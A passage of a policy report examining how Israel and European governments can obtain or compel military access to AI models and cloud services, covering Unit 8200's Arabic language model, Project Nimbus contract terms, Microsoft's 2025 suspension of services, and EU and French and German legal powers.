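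Many of these soldiers later start companies, often with people they served with. Gil Shwed, who co-founded the security firm Check Point, served in Unit 8200, as did founders of Wiz, the cloud security company that Google agreed to buy for $32 billion in 2025. When the army wants something from such a company, the buyer and the seller may well have served together. No law obliges a founder to agree to a former commander's request, but refusing one is harder than refusing a procurement official the founder has never met.

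Many soldiers stay liable for reserve duty after discharge, usually until about 40 and in some cases for longer. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army called up around 300,000 reservists, including a large part of the technology workforce. Employers can ask the army to postpone an employee's service, but they can't refuse to release the employee, and the law forbids them to dismiss anyone for serving.

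### A language model built in uniform

In March 2025 *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was training its own large language model. Commercial models handled formal Arabic better than the dialects people speak on the phone, and an intelligence agency cannot enter intercepted calls into a public chatbot. The unit therefore gathered a huge collection of intercepted Arabic conversations and messages to train its own model, which was meant to answer analysts' questions about the people they were monitoring. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had started using it.

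The unit had plenty of data but few people who had trained a model of this kind until the call-up brought in reservists with that experience. According to the same reporting, the reservists who joined the work included people whose civilian jobs were at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, one of Israel's best-known developers of language models, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. Google responded that what its employees do as reservists has no connection with the company.

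*The New York Times* gave a similar account a month later. It described soldiers of Unit 8200 working alongside reservists from the same American companies, and an Arabic chatbot that had trouble with slang and sometimes returned pictures of pipes when an officer wanted pictures of guns.

Most public information about the model's purpose and quality comes from unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts could be wrong or partial. The role of reservists is better established, because a named executive confirmed it for his own company and a former military technologist discussed the project at a public conference in 2024. None of the reports established that AI21, Google, Meta or Microsoft supplied a model or any code.

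That distinction answers the first of the six questions. The army needs an Israeli company's consent to use its product, but not to use what its staff know. Suppose a start-up in Haifa has the best speech model for Gazan Arabic, and its founders refuse to license it to the army. An engineer who copied the model's parameters onto a military server would breach her duty of confidentiality. But when the army calls her up, she still knows which data mattered, which training runs failed and how long to train. With the army's own recordings and an open-weight model to start from, she might rebuild much of the start-up's model in a few months without the founders' consent.

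Engineers called up for reserve duty can also refuse, but they risk prison. In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 signed a public letter saying that they would no longer take part in surveillance of Palestinians, and the army later dismissed them from the reserves. Israel's Supreme Court had ruled in 2002 that the state does not have to accept selective refusal, meaning objection to particular missions rather than to military service in general. The legal penalties therefore apply to the individual's decision, and the employer has no say in it.

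### What else draws Israeli companies in

The Defence Ministry's research directorate, known by the Hebrew acronym Mafat, also pays for early development and for trials with army units. In January 2025 the ministry set up a separate administration for AI and autonomy. The trials may matter more to a young company than the grants, because a product the Israeli army has used in combat is easier to sell to other armies.

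Individual contracts can be modest. In August 2026 the ministry ordered 14.9 million shekels' worth (a few million dollars) of what Jeen Technologies calls its sovereign AI platform, a system to support intelligence, operations and decision-making. This was the ministry's largest order yet from Jeen's defence subsidiary, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*. Suppliers generally call a system "sovereign" if the customer can run it without depending on a foreign company. The ministry is paying partly for that independence, since the seller of such a system would have little power to stop the service later (question 4).

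Technology developed in the army can also spread to civilian ministries. The Israeli computing site People and Computers reported in June 2026 that civilian ministries would adopt a data system, developed by Mafat and the army, that lets officials draw on many databases at once. A company that helps to build such a system but has reservations about it would do better to restrict how the system is used than who can use it. A ban on profiling individuals still applies after the system moves to another ministry, whereas officials could negotiate away a clause that limits the system to the Defence Ministry.

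An Israeli firm can in principle put such limits in a contract (question 3), but public examples are hard to find. No major Israeli AI company is publicly known to have turned the army away. As in China, this doesn't show that all of them were content, but the most likely reasons for the lack of refusals are different. Many founders regard the army as their own former unit, and a public refusal during the war that began in 2023 would have driven away staff and customers at home.

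### What Israeli law can require

Four statutes bear on whether the state could compel a company (question 5). Parliament wrote all of them before today's AI existed.

| Law | What it allows | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of Products and Services Law, 1957 | Ministers can regulate the production and supply of goods and services by order | Usable only during a declared state of emergency, which parliament has kept renewing |
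| Emergency Labour Service Law, 1967 | The labour minister can order staff of essential enterprises to keep working | Permanent law; the minister's powers apply only once an emergency activates them |
| Equipment Registration and Mobilisation Law, 1987 | The army can register private equipment in advance and take it during a call-up, with payment | Permanent law |
| Defence Export Control Law, 2007 | Companies need a licence to market or export defence goods, know-how and services | Permanent law |

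Unlike reserve duty, the labour law keeps people in their civilian jobs. Ministers used it after October 2023 to keep essential businesses running while many of their workers were away. An AI company recognised as essential could ask the army not to call up some of its engineers, but those engineers would then have to go to work. The law covers attendance at work, so it would be an awkward basis for ordering a company to license a model or remove a restriction from one.

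The equipment law fits AI less well. The army uses it to list trucks, buses, earth-moving machines and similar equipment in peacetime and collect them when it mobilises. An official could argue that a rack of AI chips is equipment, but a trained model is a file that can be copied without depriving anyone of the original, so the rules on returning equipment and paying for wear make little sense for it. No public case has tested either argument.

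The 1957 law is the broadest of the four because it expressly covers services, and a hosted AI model is a service. It applies only while Israel is under a declared state of emergency. This limit has had little effect so far because Israel has been under one since 1948, and parliament extends it for up to a year at a time.

If those powers were not enough, the government could make emergency regulations, which can override ordinary statutes for up to three months, or longer if parliament agrees. Israel's Basic Law on the government allows such regulations only to the extent the emergency requires and prohibits them from blocking access to the courts. A company facing an order could therefore petition the Supreme Court. The court hears such cases quickly by international standards, but it usually gives the army wide latitude on operational questions during fighting.

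The export law does not force anyone to sell to the army, but it matters because Israel is a small market and its defence companies have to sell abroad. The Defence Ministry, which is their customer at home, also decides whether they may market their products abroad. In November 2021, after the scandal over NSO Group's phone spyware, the ministry cut the list of countries eligible for Israeli cyber exports from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli business daily *Calcalist*. The cut showed founders how much of their revenue depends on the ministry, though it was not a punishment for refusing to sell to the army. Companies whose AI has only civilian uses are less dependent on the ministry, because the Economy Ministry handles most civilian exports of dual-use goods.

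So an Israeli developer that refused military access probably wouldn't break any law, and the state could get around the refusal most easily by calling up the developer's staff for reserve duty. The consequences of refusing (question 6) would be mainly commercial and social, and courts don't review consequences of that kind.

### Why the army needed foreign clouds

Foreign providers became important because the army ran short of computing power. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, then its senior information technology officer, said in a 2024 presentation that the war had strained the army's own servers and made it rely more on outside companies. The screen behind her showed the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) described the presentation.

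According to internal company data obtained by the AP, the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the October attack. By July 2024 the army had doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers to more than 13.6 petabytes. The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare* puts this at about 350 times the space needed to store every book in the Library of Congress. The army's use of Microsoft's computing servers also rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

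The often-repeated 200-fold figure partly reflects how little the army used these tools before the war. It also measures consumption, which could come from translating documents as easily as from intelligence work. Server use rose much less, and is a better guide to how far the army's computing as a whole shifted.

A military can use a developer's models without the developer's direct consent. OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with the Israeli military, but the army could use OpenAI's models because Microsoft sells them through Azure. Some tools require no contract. *The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza had used the face-matching feature of Google Photos, a free consumer service, to look for people on their lists.

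### Project Nimbus

Most of Israel's arrangements with Google and Amazon come under Project Nimbus, a government cloud programme. In April 2021 the two companies won the tender, worth about $1.2 billion, ahead of Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Israel Hayom (2021) reported that the project would serve the public sector and the military, though some data would stay off the cloud. Google and Amazon promised to build data centres in Israel, which keeps government data out of reach of foreign regulators.

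The evidence on what Nimbus allows comes from four kinds of source, which don't agree.

In 2021, reporters asked whether the companies could cut off services under pressure from a boycott. Zviel Ganz of the Israeli Finance Ministry's legal department said that the tender did not allow it and that the companies also could not deny service to particular government bodies.

In 2024 The Intercept reported that Israel requires two of its leading arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, to use the Nimbus clouds. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) then reported, based on an email and other documents, that Google's general terms of service do not cover the Nimbus contract. *Time* had already seen a draft contract that gave the Defence Ministry its own entry point into Google's cloud. In May 2025 The Intercept (2025)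 described an internal Google document, parts of which *The New York Times* had published, in which the company acknowledged before bidding that it would be unable to oversee how Israel used its tools. Google bid even though, according to press accounts, a consultancy it had hired to assess the human rights risks had advised it to keep AI tools away from Israel's security agencies.

In October 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported on leaked Finance Ministry papers that included a finalised version of the contract. According to *The Wire*, which republished the *+972* article, one term bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaches the companies' terms of service. *The Jerusalem Post* likewise reported that the companies can't suspend or withdraw Israel's access on those grounds.

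The other term they reported, now known as the "wink", applies if a foreign court orders a cloud company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. Under the leaked terms, the company would then send Israel a payment whose size matched the telephone code of the court's country, so 1,000 shekels would point to the United States (+1) and 3,900 to Italy (+39). If sending that payment were also illegal, the company would owe 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. Lawyers consulted by *The Guardian* thought the arrangement might break American and European laws on secret orders. The wink shows how far the drafters went to protect Israel from pressure on its suppliers, including from the suppliers' own governments, but it doesn't limit the companies' right to refuse Israel.

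The companies have answered in general terms. In 2024 a Google spokesperson said that Nimbus customers are ministries which "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the statement alongside the report on the arms makers. After the leak, both companies denied evading any legal obligation, and Israel's Finance Ministry denied making companies break the law.

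Some of the companies' statements are easier to reconcile with the leaked contract than they seem. When The Intercept asked Google in 2025 about its control over Nimbus, Google replied with an old statement referring to the "Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy that govern it". That wording would be accurate if Nimbus had its own terms, looser than those other customers accept. Saying that Nimbus is "not directed at" military work is also a weaker claim than saying it is "not available for" it. In their denials after the leak, the companies mostly addressed the wink, which could get them into trouble with courts at home, and said less about the ban on suspending service. Neither company has published a clause that would let it act against misuse. Ganz's 2021 answer supports the leaked contract, so it is reasonable to believe the leak on this point.

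Google could break the contract, but Israeli contract law makes enforcement an ordinary remedy, whereas an American court would more often award money. Because the servers are in Israel and local staff run them, a court there could order the service to continue and expect Google to comply. Google could also decline new business. The reported terms stop it from restricting services it provides, but they don't obviously oblige it to develop something it doesn't sell. Google has shown little sign of holding back, however. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Google staff had hurried to meet the Defence Ministry's requests for AI tools in the weeks after the October 2023 attack, partly because one employee feared that the ministry would otherwise turn to Amazon.

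Trump's June 2026 rule against suppliers disabling military systems has a similar aim. If the leaked papers are accurate, Israel had secured such a restriction by contract five years earlier from two of the world's largest technology companies, which accepted it to win the tender.

### Microsoft's review and what it switched off

Microsoft lost that tender but kept its older business with the Israeli Defence Ministry. The AP reported that a 2021 contract was worth about $133 million over three years. Microsoft (2025) described the relationship as "standard commercial" and said the ministry accepts the same acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct as other customers.

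*The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200 had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure. They described a system that could hold millions of calls a day, and stored data equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, most of it in the Netherlands. Their reporting relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

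Nine days later Microsoft, whose May review had found no breach, announced a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with outside technical help. The investigators had no access to the ministry's files, so they worked from Microsoft's own records, which Smith said included financial statements, internal documents and messages. From these they could see how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

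On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Reuters, in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with Microsoft's terms.

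Microsoft's cut-off was narrower than some headlines implied. The company still provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure and Azure's AI services, including translation, and still helps Israel defend its networks. It has described the decision as enforcing its terms against particular uses, and has never said it would stop working with the army.

It is less certain where the calls went. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted, and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. Amazon has not confirmed this. Microsoft says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing platform, citing public reporting. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access* reports the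 Israeli military's claim that the unit had backed up its data before Microsoft cut off its access and suffered no operational damage.

The army had an obvious interest in saying so. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* judged at the time that there was no easy alternative, since moving to another provider would mean transferring huge amounts of data and retraining staff over several months. Both accounts may be right, because copying recordings is fairly quick, while rebuilding the software that searches and translates them takes longer. Nobody outside the army has shown that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft made the unit move, but only the army has the facts to tell whether the ban had any further effect.

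The Decoder criticises the review for never examining the contents of the data. The criticism is partly fair, because Microsoft can't say from its own work whether the files held what the reporters described. But a provider that read its customers' files to check on them would worry hospitals and banks at least as much as armies, and the consumption records were enough for the decision.

### Why Microsoft could act

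| | Google and Amazon under Nimbus | Microsoft in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Tender terms set by Israel | Microsoft's standard commercial terms |
| Suspension for misuse | Barred, according to the leaked contract | Allowed, and used |
| Location of the data | Data centres in Israel | The Netherlands, for the storage it disabled |
| Nearest regulators | Israeli | Dutch and other European |

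The most important difference between Microsoft and the other two companies, Google and Amazon, was the contract. Microsoft's own terms banned mass surveillance, and it could enforce that ban without asking anyone. If it had won the Nimbus tender in 2021, it would presumably have signed the same terms as Google and Amazon.

Microsoft's freedom to cancel was partly luck. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026) describes Microsoft as the only one of the three big cloud companies without a special agreement with the Israeli government and the Defence Ministry. According to people in the industry, the agreements with Amazon and Google make it hard for those companies to cancel unilaterally. This is industry opinion rather than independent proof of the terms, but it is consistent with the leaked papers.

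European law gave Microsoft a reason to use its freedom. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the servers' location in Europe exposed the company to a material legal risk that alarmed it. Globes reports much the same, and adds that campaigners had identified the European servers as Microsoft's weak point. The Nimbus providers largely avoid this kind of risk because their data centres are in Israel.

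Microsoft also faced pressure from inside the company. Employees interrupted Satya Nadella's conference speech in May 2025, and in August protesters got into Smith's office, after which the company dismissed two of them. Google had faced protests too, but in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people over sit-ins against Nimbus and did not change the contract. Protest probably made Microsoft examine the use of its services more closely, but it could disable services only because its contract allowed it to.

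The people who knew most about the account were in Israel, and this weakened Microsoft's control more than the contract did. IHRB attributes the clean result of the first review partly to their silence. In 2026 a team from headquarters travelled to Israel and, Globes reported, concluded that local management had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The general manager, Alon Haimovich, left, as did several managers in the subsidiary's governance department, and Microsoft placed the Israeli office under its French one. The June summary does not mention the departures, but it says Microsoft will re-examine how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An engineer with an Israeli clearance may know what a project is for and be legally unable to tell her manager in Seattle, so the state's control over individuals extends to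 employees of foreign companies.

Microsoft also promised to do human rights checks earlier, before it signs national security contracts, and has opened a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. These changes would help most with future customers.

### What the cut-off cost Microsoft

Microsoft lost Israeli government business, but it faced no legal penalty, and no official threatened it with anything like a supply chain risk designation. By May 2026, according to estimates Globes cited, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mostly simple applications such as office software. The Finance Ministry separately decided to replace Microsoft Office with Google's equivalent across government.

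It is hard to tell how much of this the refusal caused. Ministries had been moving to the tender's winners since 2021, and the Finance Ministry had its own reasons for wanting a single supplier. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) lists the lost tender first among the company's setbacks, followed by the break with Unit 8200. In August Microsoft hired Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade and had worked with the army, to repair its standing.

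The Defence Ministry has been slower to leave Microsoft than the rest of the government. It kept its Windows and Office licences despite the Finance Ministry's pressure to switch. The contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. The terms of the renewal matter more than the price, because the ministry now knows what Microsoft's standard conditions allow and has good reason to ask for the conditions that Google and Amazon reportedly accepted.

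## Europe: dual-use rules, defence funding and national powers

Israel secured its terms with Google and Amazon through a single national tender, but the European Union has no equivalent buyer. Its institutions write common rules on exports and AI and fund some defence research and production, while each of the 27 member states equips its own forces and keeps its own emergency powers. The EU treaty leaves national security to the member states alone. A European developer therefore has to ask the six questions of both Brussels and its own government, whose answers usually matter more.

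The EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets governments stop exports from the Union. None of its articles obliges a company to sell, although its name often leads people to think a defence ministry can demand dual-use technology. If a Munich lab turns down the German army, it has exported nothing, so the regulation doesn't apply to its decision.

### What the Dual-Use Regulation covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires companies to get a licence before exporting any goods, software or technology listed in Annex I, the common control list. Exporting includes sending software electronically, or making it available, to people outside the Union. Sales between member states generally need no licence, except for a few very sensitive items such as stealth technology.

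National authorities decide on export licences. In Germany, the export control office, BAFA, does this. General licences cover many exports to close allies, and any exporter that meets the conditions can use them. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan among the destinations.

The EU's dual-use list covers much of the hardware behind AI but does not appear to have an entry for general AI models. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the 2025 version added advanced computing chips. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export software company AEB, summarises the latest update, which took effect on 20 November 2026. It mentions chip-making equipment, special materials and gas turbine technology among the additions, but no AI models.

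A model can still come under the list indirectly. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that software needs a licence if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs one if it is required for a listed item to reach the performance that triggers control. A model trained to pick out submarines for a controlled sonar system would probably meet at least one of these tests, while an ordinary language model would meet neither. Brockmann notes that states interpret the tests differently, and that some companies may not realise they are exporters.

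Published models are mostly exempt from EU dual-use export controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contains the 2025 list, exempts technology in the public domain, broadly meaning that anyone may pass it on without restriction. A developer that publishes its weights on such terms needs no export licence, even if a foreign army downloads them. Model terms that restrict redistribution might put the exemption in doubt, so a developer that tries to keep its open-weight model out of military hands could face more export paperwork than one that doesn't.

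Article 4 contains a "catch-all" for items that aren't on the list. An authority can require a licence by telling the exporter that an item may be used for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use has to report it and wait for a decision. "Military end-use" means building the item into listed military equipment, or using it to make, test or maintain such equipment. The definition may therefore not cover a tool that a Spanish firm sells to an embargoed army's headquarters for summarising staff reports, although sanctions would probably block the sale on other grounds. The military catch-all doesn't apply to exports to countries under no arms embargo, such as the United States.

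Member states may go further and require a licence whenever an exporter has grounds for suspecting one of these uses. A table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Italy, Austria, Finland and Sweden have done so, while Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland have not. A state can also control extra items through its own list, which other member states may then apply to their own exporters. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published the latest collection of these lists in July. If Europe ever controls general AI models, it may well start with one government listing them and others applying that entry to their own exporters.

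Export licensing gives the Israeli Defence Ministry some leverage over domestic companies. European governments have less, because most of an AI lab's products need no export licence. When one is needed, the authority can lawfully refuse it only because of the risks of the export, not because the lab is reluctant to work with the country's own army.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others, such as policing, hiring and credit scoring. But Article 2 excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a private contractor or a ministry. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time, and press accounts from September and October still describe the exclusion as in force.

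The Act exempts AI systems only where they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose a lab sells the same assistant to a hospital group, a police force and an army. The lab must meet the Act's requirements because it also sells the assistant for civilian purposes. The hospital group and the police must follow the rules for their own uses, but the army doesn't have to. If the army later lends its adapted version to the police for a fraud investigation, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the system complies.

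The EU AI Act has separate rules for the model underneath the assistant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes documentation duties for every general-purpose model and further duties for models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute. The Commission's guidelines treat offering a model through an online interface as placing it on the market. Article 2's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so a lab that also sells its civilian model to an army still has these duties.

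A lab might refuse by arguing that removing a model's safeguards for the ministry would conflict with its duty to reduce systemic risk. The argument would probably fail, because the AI Act leaves the member states' national security powers untouched, and a version that only the ministry receives is arguably not on the civilian market. TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) concludes that a European lab refusing a military use has "only its contract to stand on". That is right about the Act, but it overlooks the ordinary courts.

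For question 3, the exclusion means that the AI Act does not contain the limits Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon. A clause allowing "any lawful use" could still restrict a European government more than the American one, because fewer uses would be lawful. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect constitutional privacy rights even when it monitors foreigners abroad, whereas OpenAI's surveillance clause protects only Americans.

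### How the money draws developers in

European institutions attract developers mainly with funding (question 2). The European Defence Fund has supported joint defence research and development since 2021, with a budget of nearly €8 billion over seven years. Its rules bar funding for lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over strikes against people. Legislators set this restriction, which is close to one of Anthropic's two limits. It applies only to projects the Fund finances, so a member state can pay for such a weapon from its own budget.

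The Union's far larger research programme, Horizon Europe, originally required its projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. In 2025 lawmakers amended several programmes to admit more defence work. The preamble to the amendments, published on EUR-Lex, describes support for dual-use and defence-related technology as a step towards European defence readiness. Within Horizon Europe, the change mainly applied to the European Innovation Council, which invests in start-ups. The Commission has also proposed letting the next research programme, from 2028, fund dual-use work more widely. Engineers who join a publicly funded lab can no longer assume that the source of a grant shows whether the work is for civil or military use.

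Under the SAFE loan scheme, adopted in May 2025, the EU can lend governments up to €150 billion for defence equipment, mostly for joint purchases. The Commission approved the first national plans in January 2026. For the more advanced categories of equipment, which include AI, the contractor must be able to change the product's design without restrictions from a country outside the scheme. A system built around a closed American model would have difficulty meeting that condition, since its European seller can't alter the model or be sure of keeping access to it.

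The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) entered into force on 30 December 2025. *EDIP takes force*, a guide by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, puts its budget at €1.2 billion until 2027, plus €300 million to support Ukraine. Recipients must have their management in the Union or an associated country. A company controlled by a country outside that group can take part only if it gives guarantees approved by a member state. Start-ups that hope for this money therefore have a reason to be careful about selling a controlling stake to American investors, and those that have already sold one have less reason to take military work.

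All these sums are large compared with a young lab's revenue but small compared with what the biggest American developers earn from civilian customers. None of the programmes penalises companies that don't apply.

### Could EDIP's priority orders reach an AI company?

EDIP also contains the EU's nearest equivalent to the Defense Production Act. The European Parliament and Council's *EDIP Regulation* (2025) sets sharply different rules for weapons and for the inputs used to make them.

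The Commission can ask a company to prioritise an order for defence products, but only after the Council, which represents member states' governments, has declared a security-related supply crisis. The request must state that the company "is free to refuse". Fines of up to €300,000 apply only if a company accepts the request and then fails to honour it, deliberately or through gross negligence.

The Commission has stronger powers over components, raw materials and services that are critical to making defence products but are not defence products themselves. Once the Council has declared a supply crisis, a member state in difficulty can ask the Commission to step in, and the company normally has five working days to accept or give detailed reasons for refusing. The Commission can then impose a binding order at a fair price if the states where the company produces and where it has its management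 both agree. A company can be excused if it is unable to deliver or if the order would place an unreasonable burden on it.

An AI model could fall on either side of this line. The Union's military list includes software specially designed for military use, so a model trained to guide a missile would probably count as a defence product, and its developer could refuse. If a lab's general vision model inspects motors at several drone factories and the lab announces that it will stop serving arms suppliers, a binding order is conceivable, because the model isn't a defence product but may be a service critical to making one. An assistant that drafts memos for ministry staff falls into neither group. The developer of the general vision model may therefore be more exposed to compulsion than the developer of the missile-guidance model.

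Such an order would still require an unusual crisis. The Council must find that serious disruption is occurring or imminent, and that governments are likely to respond in ways that damage the single market. Software shortages are rare because software is easy to copy, although a provider can withdraw a hosted service. The order must specify the product and quantity, and the text does not provide for making a developer retrain a model or drop its usage policy.

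The penalty is also low enough that some labs would pay it rather than act against their principles. For each working day of deliberate or grossly negligent non-compliance, it is at most 1.5 percent of the company's average daily turnover, or 0.5 percent for small and medium-sized firms. A lab with €365 million in annual revenue would pay up to €15,000 a day.

### France: Mistral and the power to requisition

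The French armed forces deal directly with Mistral AI, Europe's largest AI lab. In March 2025 the armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a cooperation protocol with the company. A three-year framework agreement followed, and the ministry notified Mistral of the award on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement gives all the armed forces, and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, access to Mistral's models, software and services, according to Marchandon's *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

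The work goes beyond office tasks to robotics, automation and embedded systems (software that runs inside a device), according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). OpenAI treats cloud-only deployment as a safeguard against autonomous weapons. A developer that helps put models on devices can't make that argument, and Mistral doesn't seem to want to. TNW reports that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered Pope Leo XIV's call for AI disarmament by saying that Europe faces threatening adversaries and that "we do need to have our own capabilities".

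Mistral's consent therefore isn't in doubt, but the ministry doesn't depend on it entirely (question 1), because the company has published many models under a licence that allows any use. The French state also owns a small stake in Mistral through its public investment bank, Bpifrance.

It is harder to tell which uses Mistral may forbid, because neither side appears to have published the agreement's terms on use. Its position on stopping the service (question 4) looks weak, because the models run on the ministry's own infrastructure and French law normally requires a supplier to keep performing a public contract even when the state has breached it. In a 2014 case involving the leasing company Grenke, France's highest administrative court allowed some contracts to include a right for the supplier to end them over such a breach. Even then, the supplier must first give the public body a chance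 to object, and the body can insist on continued service for reasons of public interest.

France also has the broadest compulsory power of the states compared here that have independent courts (question 5). Parliament rewrote the requisition rules in the military planning law of August 2023. The government can requisition by decree any person, company, goods or service needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities, the protection of the population or the country's territory. It can do the same to honour France's international defence commitments. France need not be at war. The state compensates losses, and refusing to comply is a crime.

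"Any service" plainly covers access to a hosted model. The power to requisition people matters at least as much, because the state could direct a lab's engineers to install and run the system. It is less clear whether the state could make them train a different model, for much the same reason as under the Defense Production Act.

The same 2023 law lets the state order companies with defence contracts, and their subcontractors, to fulfil those contracts ahead of other business. The rule does not apply to a lab that has never signed one. If a lab signs a small contract to summarise documents, the state could later order it to prioritise that work, but only what the contract covers.

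French governments have requisitioned goods and workers under other laws. In March 2020 they requisitioned stocks of protective masks, and in October 2022 they ordered striking fuel depot workers back to their posts. No government is known to have requisitioned an AI model.

### Germany: emergency supply laws, Helsing and the universities

Germany's compulsory powers come from several older statutes. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the state can already oblige companies to prioritise certain deliveries in a crisis, and occasionally in peacetime, under laws including the Bundesleistungsgesetz and the Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz.

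Germany's Bundesleistungsgesetz, from the 1950s, lets authorities demand the use of property and certain services for defence purposes, against payment. Its drafters had vehicles, buildings and repair work in mind, so it is easier to apply to a server than to a trained model. The Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz, from the 1960s, lets the government regulate the production and supply of industrial goods by ordinance. The government can generally use its strongest provisions only after parliament has declared a state of tension or defence, or has specially approved their use. This is a real safeguard because declaring a state of tension takes a two-thirds majority. In peacetime, a German lab has more legal room to refuse government demands than a French one.

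| Power | What it reaches | What has to happen first | Position of an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDIP request | Defence products | Council declares a security-related supply crisis | Free to refuse |
| EDIP order | Non-defence inputs to arms production | Council declares a supply crisis; states concerned agree | Bound, unless unable to deliver or under unreasonable burden |
| French requisition | People, goods and services | Decree citing a serious threat or defence commitments | Bound, but can go to court |
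| French priority power | Supplies under defence contracts | Order from the state | Bound only if it has such a contract |
| Bundesleistungsgesetz | Mainly property, transport and works | Defence need or grave danger | Untested for models |
| Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz | Mainly industrial goods | Usually a vote in parliament | Untested for models |

The German armed forces also get access to civilian AI through intermediaries. Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021, makes military software and strike drones. It began with AI for existing weapons, including electronic warfare on the Eurofighter jet. Because it has focused on defence from the start, it has no civilian usage policy. It does restrict its customers, saying it works only with democracies. TNW reports that Mistral has been building defence models with Helsing since early 2025. This gives a German arms company access to a French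 lab's expertise without an agreement between the lab and the German army. If Mistral wanted to rule out particular uses, it would have to write those restrictions into its agreement with Helsing and rely on Helsing to pass them on, as Anthropic had to rely on contractors.

Researchers at German universities have been able to refuse military work as a group through a "civil clause" (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to do research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. More than 70 institutions have adopted one, starting with the University of Bremen in 1986. Most of the clauses are self-imposed, and their wording ranges from a firm rule to a statement of aspiration. The clauses can't stop the army from reading published work, and a professor who wants military funding can invoke the constitutional freedom of research.

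In 2024 Bavaria, home to Helsing and the Technical University of Munich, banned clauses that confine university research to civilian use. The law also lets the state require universities to cooperate with the armed forces where national security demands it. Opponents challenged it in Bavaria's Constitutional Court the following year. The law applies to institutions, and an individual researcher's freedom to choose her subject should still protect her from an order to work on a weapon. Even so, Bavaria has done more in peacetime to stop universities, which have no product to withhold, from refusing military work than the federal government has done with any AI company.

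### If a developer refused its own ministry

No European equivalent of the open break between Anthropic and the Pentagon is publicly known. Resilience Media found none in early 2026, and TNW wrote in September that nobody had tested such a case. The laws above are enough to work through a hypothetical one.

Suppose a lab in Lyon has the best closed model in Europe for analysing satellite images. The armed forces ministry wants a copy on a classified network to rank possible targets, with no limits on use. The lab offers the model only for mapping and disaster relief.

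The lab's best protection is that it hasn't signed a contract. French law, like EU law, protects freedom of contract, and no statute obliges a company to bid for military work. The ministry would normally go elsewhere. It could ask Mistral, buy an American product through a contractor, or have its own engineers adapt an open-weight model. Any of these would be quicker than a legal fight unless the lab's model were far ahead.

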